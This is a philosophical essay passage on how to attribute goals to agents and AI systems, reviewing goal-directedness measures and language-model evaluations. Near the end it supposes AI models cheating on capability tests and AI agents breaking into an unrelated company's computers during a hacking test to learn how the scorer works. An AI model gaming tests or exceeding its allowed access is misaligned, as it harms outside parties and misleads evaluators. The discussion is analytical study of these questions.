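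Such experiments can still help show whether an agent has something like a goal. If we edit one entry in Block's machine, we change what it says at one point in one conversation. If we could remove Aunt Bertha's liking for tea, we would change what she says in thousands of conversations, as well as what she buys and where she goes in the afternoon. That is good evidence that she has something like a goal and the machine doesn't, but it isn't evidence that she likes tea, because an Aunt Bertha who hated tea and always sought what she hated would change in the same ways. As with Veedrac's sign bit, we would still need to know whether the variable we changed stands for liking or hating.

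### What could fix the sign

To choose between the two engineers, we have to connect the sign of w to something besides the behaviour that w produces. Suppose the lamp charges the robot's battery, and the robot learns by raising w each time this happens. On something like Schroeder's theory, charging is a reward for the robot, so a high w means that it wants to reach the lamp. The second engineer could still say that the robot learns to seek whatever it hates. To reject that description, we have to accept that something is a reward partly because it strengthens the behaviour leading to it.

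Learning gives a second sign to compare with the first. Suppose the lamp damages the robot, and w falls a little after each visit. A robot that at first drives to the lamp will eventually avoid it. So if learning determines what an agent wants, an anti-rational agent that can learn will tend to correct itself, unless a loose wire keeps its learning from affecting its choices.

A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed using this idea to learn what people want. In the commenter's example, a toddler repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. At first he puts the cricket in his mouth and cries, but by the fiftieth time he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. An observer only needs to assume that the toddler gradually learns to choose what he prefers, not that he was rational from the start. The observer can also begin to treat crying and smiling as evidence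 of what he prefers.

This assumption is much weaker than full rationality, and it is plausible for cupcakes but less so for cigarettes. Smoking becomes a more reliable habit with practice, so the observer would conclude that a smoker who wishes to quit wants to smoke.

Felt quality gives the most natural answer for the unhappy man, since misery feels bad to him whatever he does about it. Despite his doubts about behaviour, Putnam thought nobody could be in severe pain without knowing it. But *Pleasure and Desire* reports that most philosophers analyse pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience we want to have or continue. If they are right, we can't use pleasure to find out what someone wants, because we would need to know what he wants before we could call his experience a pleasure.

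*Pleasure and Desire* proposes instead that pleasure and displeasure represent things as good or bad because they carry information about what is good or bad for the organism. This avoids the circle, but it makes the sign of a feeling depend on its biological role. Strawson would say that wanting is connected more directly to pleasant and unpleasant experience. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that the Weather Watchers refute theories based on action, but complains that Strawson hardly argues for his own claim. Still, it is hard to believe that a man in agony might be enjoying himself without realising it. Even if we cannot explain what makes agony bad, we can be more confident that it is bad than that any theory of desire is correct.

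Causal history can fix the sign even if the agent feels nothing. Suppose an animal has a state like w because its ancestors found more food when that state led them towards light. On Millikan and Papineau's view, the state's function is to bring the animal to light. If an animal born with two nerves crossed flees from light, it still desires light, but the desire fails to perform its function. So an individual can be anti-rational, but a whole species could not always have been so, because the state would never have acquired its function. Lewis reached a similar conclusion by comparing a person with other people instead of with the person's ancestors.

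Using history to settle an agent's goals has drawbacks too. It implies that if an exact copy of the animal came together by chance, the copy would have no desires, even though it would have the same brain. If functions come from natural selection, we might also have to say that people's desires are really about reproduction, which Christiano rightly said was not what we were looking for. A chess program's history is less of a problem, because it includes a programmer who wanted the program to win.

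For a simple animal or a tool, history is probably the best guide to the sign, since there may be no feelings to go by. For a person, feeling should usually count for more, at least if we want to know how well his life is going. If the unhappy man enjoys happiness, once learned to seek it, and began to avoid it only after an injury, then feeling, learning and history all suggest that he wants to be happy. But suppose misery has always strengthened his habits, even though it felt terrible. Then learning suggests that his goal is misery, feeling suggests that it is happiness, and we could not settle which to call his goal even with a complete map of his brain.

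## Attributing goals to artificial systems

The programmer of a chess program can tell us what its scores are for. Many newer systems learn from rewards or from huge amounts of text, and nobody writes down their goals. They may also lack feelings or an evolutionary history that could settle the sign of their utility function. Researchers have therefore designed tests, mostly based on behaviour, to determine whether a system has a goal, what the goal is, and how fully the system uses its abilities to reach it.

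### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a contest between two kinds of description. A device description lists how a system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and adds that the system pursues it with some rate of error. The observer gives each kind a starting probability of one half, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

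P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The probabilities on the right are averages over all the agents, or all the devices, that the observer considers. A falling stone is classed as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room if it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near this temperature". The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, but it is still naturally described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a list of its numerical weights would be enormous.

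Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, so there were about 10^14 possible sets of rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons. The odds below follow from their figures.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
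| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

These verdicts match what most people would say, but they depend on what the observer assumes an agent can do. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back towards another. The observer strongly favoured the agent description if it assumed that agents could change their goals, and the device description if it assumed they couldn't.

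The verdicts also depend on keeping the devices simple. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that if we measure simplicity by program length alone, describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount to the length, because the device can contain a program that works out what the agent would do. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same fact to show that "it wants nothing" is always a fairly short description. The triangle's devices couldn't work out an agent's choices in this way because they reacted only to their last move and the square ahead.

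We might expect this method to exclude perverse agents, since it treats an agent as an optimiser that makes errors. But the error rate can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between two actions, one of which is better for its supposed goal. If it picks the better action k times, the formula gives its behaviour a probability of

1 / (11 × C(10, k)),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of ten. This is 1/11 if the agent always picks the better action and also 1/11 if it never does. If it picks the better action five times, the probability is only 1/2,772. So with two actions, a perfect minimiser looks exactly as much like an agent as a perfect maximiser does. With four actions, the minimiser's behaviour becomes about 59,000 times less likely, because the model spreads errors evenly over the three inferior actions and has no way to single out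 the worst.

### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. That method also struggles with very simple systems, since the description of a single yes-or-no decision is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

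Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. If we then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, but a clockwork mouse that always goes right will not. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way has the same effect.

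These experiments leave open whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about which square it is on. To find out, we can give the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

We can't learn from the procedure whether the mouse likes cheese. A mouse that loathed cheese and avoided it competently would go left at first, then go right once we had moved the cheese. A mouse that loathed cheese but always did the worst thing for avoiding it would behave just like a mouse that loved cheese. All three mice change their decision rules when the cheese moves, and the procedure checks only for a change. We can distinguish the competent cheese hater by its direction, but we can tell the other two apart only by assuming that mice pursue what they like. To prove that the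 procedure works, Kenton and colleagues do assume that agents optimise.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in cold weather even if we altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process that trains a program by rewards as an agent, but not the finished program, which keeps the same policy even if the effects of its actions change. A language model may be an intermediate case, because its training has finished but we can still tell it, as we could tell a person, that its actions now have different effects.

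The number of agents can also depend on how much detail we include when we describe a system. One common kind of learning program has a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose an action. If we include both parts, the test finds two agents: a critic that aims at accurate predictions and an actor that aims at actions the critic rates highly. If we leave the internal parts out, the test finds one agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

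They also apply the adaptation test to a proposal to stop recommendation systems from manipulating people. Designers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The system would then seem to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But designers would probably build the model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, those records would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though nobody designed it to.

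### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure of degree called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy means randomness. Under MEG, a system pursues a utility function U to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict its behaviour.

To compute it, we first list every average utility that some policy could achieve under U. For each one, we find the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these are the policies of Boltzmann rationality, one for each value of β from minus infinity to infinity. We then pick the policy π′ from this set that best predicts the real policy π, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

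MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(d | s) − log(1/n))].

Here d is what the system does, s is what it observes, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all its decisions. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which also gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

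We can do the same for mice that tend to avoid the cheese.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β for U | MEG for U | MEG for −U | Signed score for U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | infinity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Never | minus infinity | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A policy that minimises U scores as high as one that maximises it, because the achievable utilities include those below the random level, and so the set of predictions includes perverse policies. For the same reason, U and −U always get the same score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves more generally that multiplying U by any nonzero number leaves MEG unchanged. The defence, given in a footnote, is that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's result was an accident, and always missing the cheese is no more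 accidental than always finding it.

The last column shows an alternative from the same footnote, which makes the score negative if the system does worse than chance. This distinguishes U from −U only once somebody has decided which is the goal. If we don't know the goal and look for the utility function with the highest signed score, we will never conclude that a system is perverse, because whenever U has a negative score, −U has a positive score of the same size. As with Kosoy's measure, we would take whatever the system is good at to be its goal.

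Searching for a system's goal can lead to other mistakes. In one experiment, a program had to cross a small grid and reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region, the goal-directedness score of an optimal policy fell, because reaching a large region is easy and so provides less evidence that the program was trying to. But the score stayed high when a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so the search could ascribe a narrower goal that valued only those squares, which predicted its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had optimised it for.

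MEG also depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as the broken vacuum cleaner did when we rewarded it for circling the chair leg. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends excluding actions from the outcomes, and warns that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

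### What we can't predict from a known goal

Even when we know a system's goal, we can't always predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an observer who knows the agent's utility function and knows that the agent does whatever it expects to be best. The observer also knows that the agent is "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of each of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks those effects come about.

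One example in the paper is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We can restate the example with ten patients, where the aim is for as many as possible to recover.

| | Recover with treatment A | Recover with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 patients with good blood pressure | 2 | 4 |
| 6 patients with poor blood pressure | 2 | 2 |

The AI prefers B for these patients because six recover with B and only four with A. Then we give all ten a second drug that raises their blood pressure to the good level. It seems natural to expect the AI to keep prescribing B, since B worked for everyone whose blood pressure was already good.

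But those four patients may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being fitter. The AI could believe that, once they have the drug, four of the other six patients would recover with B and none with A, for totals of eight with B and two with A. Or it could believe that all six would recover with A and none with B, for totals of eight with A and four with B. Both beliefs fit what has happened so far. The AI would choose B in the first case and A in the second, and the observer can't tell which belief it holds.

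A theorem in the paper states exactly when an observer can rule out an action. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out A only if B would do better even in B's worst case and A's best case. Here B's worst case is 4 recoveries in 10 and A's best case is 2 + 6 = 8 in 10, so the observer can't rule out A. Now suppose nine patients in ten had good blood pressure to begin with, and half of those nine recovered with A and all of them with B. B's worst case is then 9 in 10, and A's best case is 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 in 10, so the AI will not choose A, whatever it believes about the tenth patient. Predictions are therefore safer when the new situation resembles one that was already common.

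These limits apply to an observer who has already been told the goal and can rely on the agent to pursue it. Two observers who described the AI with a negated pair would still expect the same actions. However, an observer who was wrong only about its competence would do worse than one who knew nothing. If the AI minimised recoveries, in the last case it would prescribe A, the one action that observer had ruled out. The paper also argues that we can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone whether it believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

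### Whether the measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use cases where the mouse can't affect the result. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to look for it as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0 in such cases, even if it desperately wants cheese. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* presents the score as a measure of evidence, and allows that a system may have a goal we have no evidence for. We could get that evidence by moving the mouse to a grid where its choices affect the result.

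Other objections concern how much detail we should include when we describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to prevent another mouse from having it. The adaptation test can settle many of these questions, since we can swap the cheese for a different piece or for a nut and see whether the mouse still comes. It won't settle all of them, because we can always add another detail, but a mouse's desires may not be detailed enough for every such question to have a right answer.

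A second mouse makes the calculations much harder. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the rival may be making similar judgements about it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the usual methods of handling this become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to measure goals among many interacting AI systems. But the mice may still have goals, since, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

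They also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two point-classification tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable from their internals, although they admit that the program may simply have been unsuited to the job. The experiment is weak evidence about goals in general, because anyone could presumably have identified a network's task by running it on a few points. A property can also be measurable in systems whose fine structures have little in common, as temperature is in hot gas and hot iron.

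They argue more generally that any such measure describes how well a model fits a system, and so depends on who chose the model. The best reply is that a measure can be relative and still objective. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passing car, but neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, two people who agree on a utility function, a set of outcomes and a standard of comparison will calculate the same MEG for the same policy.

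This reply works for the claim that a system's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, but not for the claim that the system likes cheese, because U and −U have the same score for any choice of outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard are right on that point, though none of their cases shows it. They accept that the measures may be useful, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

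Rajcic and Søgaard suggest putting AI systems into realistic simulations and watching what happens, without ascribing goals to them. This could reveal harmful behaviour whatever its cause. But the medical example shows how a system can behave well in every simulation and then behave differently afterwards, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that it is hard to foresee how people will use these systems.

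### Ability and effort in language models

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and developers increasingly give them tasks to carry out. If a model does a task badly, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this measure:

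goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result).

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does only as well as chance. Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 7.5 and 9 centimetres high, and the model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. A random pair is 15 centimetres high on average. A model that can identify the tallest pair scores 1 if it builds the 16.5-centimetre tower. If it uses the two shortest blocks instead, its tower is 13.5 centimetres high and it scores −1, which Everitt and colleagues call "anti-goal-directedness". A less capable model that could average only 16 centimetres would score 1 if it did so.

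The models could learn a block's height only by measuring it, with a typical error of 10 per cent, but they could measure as often as they liked and average the results. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers first asked it, as a separate task, to find the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it believed were tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks between two towers of similar height. Sometimes it also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions failed at random and passages from Wikipedia appeared as distractions.

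In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't be certain that these two fell short. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Models that measured a block many times when the whole task was to find its height measured it fewer times when this was one step in building a tower. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so the scores are little guide to how current ones would perform, but the method would apply to any model.

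The method's weak point is its estimate of ability. If a model also took too few measurements in the separate task, the researchers would underestimate what it could do, and its careless towers would look like its best work. A score above 1 would reveal this mistake, but only if the model did better in the larger task than the estimate predicted. The method therefore needs some task on which we can trust the model to do its best. An experimenter who tests how careful someone is by paying her £1 to press a button relies on the same kind of trust.

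The score also describes how the model performs relative to the instruction. A model that built the shortest tower every time would correctly score −1 whether it was perverse or competently acting on a preference for short towers.

### Reading a model's map

A model may also fail because it represents the situation incorrectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The researchers showed the model a grid in text form and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

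All of the model's moves were optimal in open grids, compared with about 67 per cent in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's failures depended on how hard the grid was and not on an accidental preference, such as one for moving left.

The researchers then added a locked door, with a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. By the adaptation test, this is quite good evidence that it had fetched the key to open the door. The 17 per cent are harder to interpret. Perhaps the model wanted only to reach the goal and sometimes took a useless key by mistake, or perhaps it also wanted the key a little. When two equally short paths led to the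 goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that its training text associated keys with progress in games. That may well explain the habit, but it isn't enough to decide whether to call it a mistake, just as knowing why Ruth eats snacks isn't enough to decide whether her snacking is one.

To study how the model represented the grid, they trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares, and its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then used the probe's output as a map and checked which moves would have been optimal on it. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on this decoded map. Of the moves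 that were not optimal in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This would be an important result, because we need evidence about beliefs to reject the interpretation that a commuter runs for her train because she wants to be late and thinks running will make her late. Similarly, a model that was trying to avoid the goal but was confused about where it was might reach it as often as a model that was trying to get there.

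However, the evidence for the decoded map is mixed. Averaging over grid sizes, as the researchers did, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than the map of its supposed beliefs did. The researchers suggest that they lost information by choosing only the most likely position for the goal and for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, but allowing more possible goals also makes more moves count as optimal. They had also trained the probe to reproduce the real grid, so some of the errors in the map may come from the probe rather than the model.

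We could be more confident if changing the map changed the model's moves. In preliminary experiments, altering the model's activity in one layer had no effect. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once. They say they have not yet established that the decoded representations cause the behaviour.

They also found that the probe's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model had written out its reasoning, while a similar probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The model seems to keep less information about the grid once it has chosen a move. The beliefs we attribute to it may therefore depend on when we probe it.

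### Utility functions from a model's answers

A more direct approach is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models many pairs of outcomes, asked which they would rather have happen, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Their error model resembles Boltzmann rationality, but it assumes that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles, and a utility function fitted those answers better. The researchers took this as evidence that such models have value systems of their own.

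*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disputes that answers like these are stable. It found that the preferences language models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. Suppose, for example, that a model always picks the first option, like Rubinstein and Salant's man who takes the top file. If we ask each question in both orders and average the answers, every outcome gets the same utility, and we conclude that the model is indifferent. If we ask in only one order, we get a strict ranking that reflects only the order in which we listed the options.

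Fitting a utility function doesn't require the answers to be sincere either. A model that always named the outcome it valued least would be just as consistent, and the same method would produce its utility function with the ranking reversed. We can reduce both worries by checking whether a model acts on its stated preferences during a task. But if its answers and actions conflict, we need some further reason to decide which of them reflects its goals.

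### Cheating and motives

The organisation METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Suppose a model cheats on some of the tasks. Its time horizon might be 10 hours if we count those attempts as failures and 240 hours if we count them as successes, even though its behaviour is the same. Whether the attempts succeeded, and so how capable the model is by this measure, depends on whether its goal was to get a passing mark or to do the tasks as the testers intended.

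The lower estimate is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model with honest work, while the higher one may be more useful to someone worried about what it could do in pursuit of a goal of its own. Neither person can first measure the model's competence and then infer its goal, because measuring competence requires assuming a goal.

Motives raise a similar problem. During a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents might break into the computers of an unrelated company. Investigators might then read the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other, and conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

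The break-in fits either motive, so the agents' reasoning and messages matter most. They are only indirect evidence of the agents' goals, since what an agent writes is also part of its policy and may leave out some of what affects its choices. Messages are probably better evidence than private reasoning if other agents acted on them, because we can then see what the messages led to.

Even if the investigators are right, understanding the scorer may have been only a means to a higher score. The adaptation test suggests a way to find out, which is to give agents in a similar test a full description of the scorer beforehand. Agents that only wanted to understand the scorer would then have no reason to break in anywhere, but agents that wanted the answers still would.
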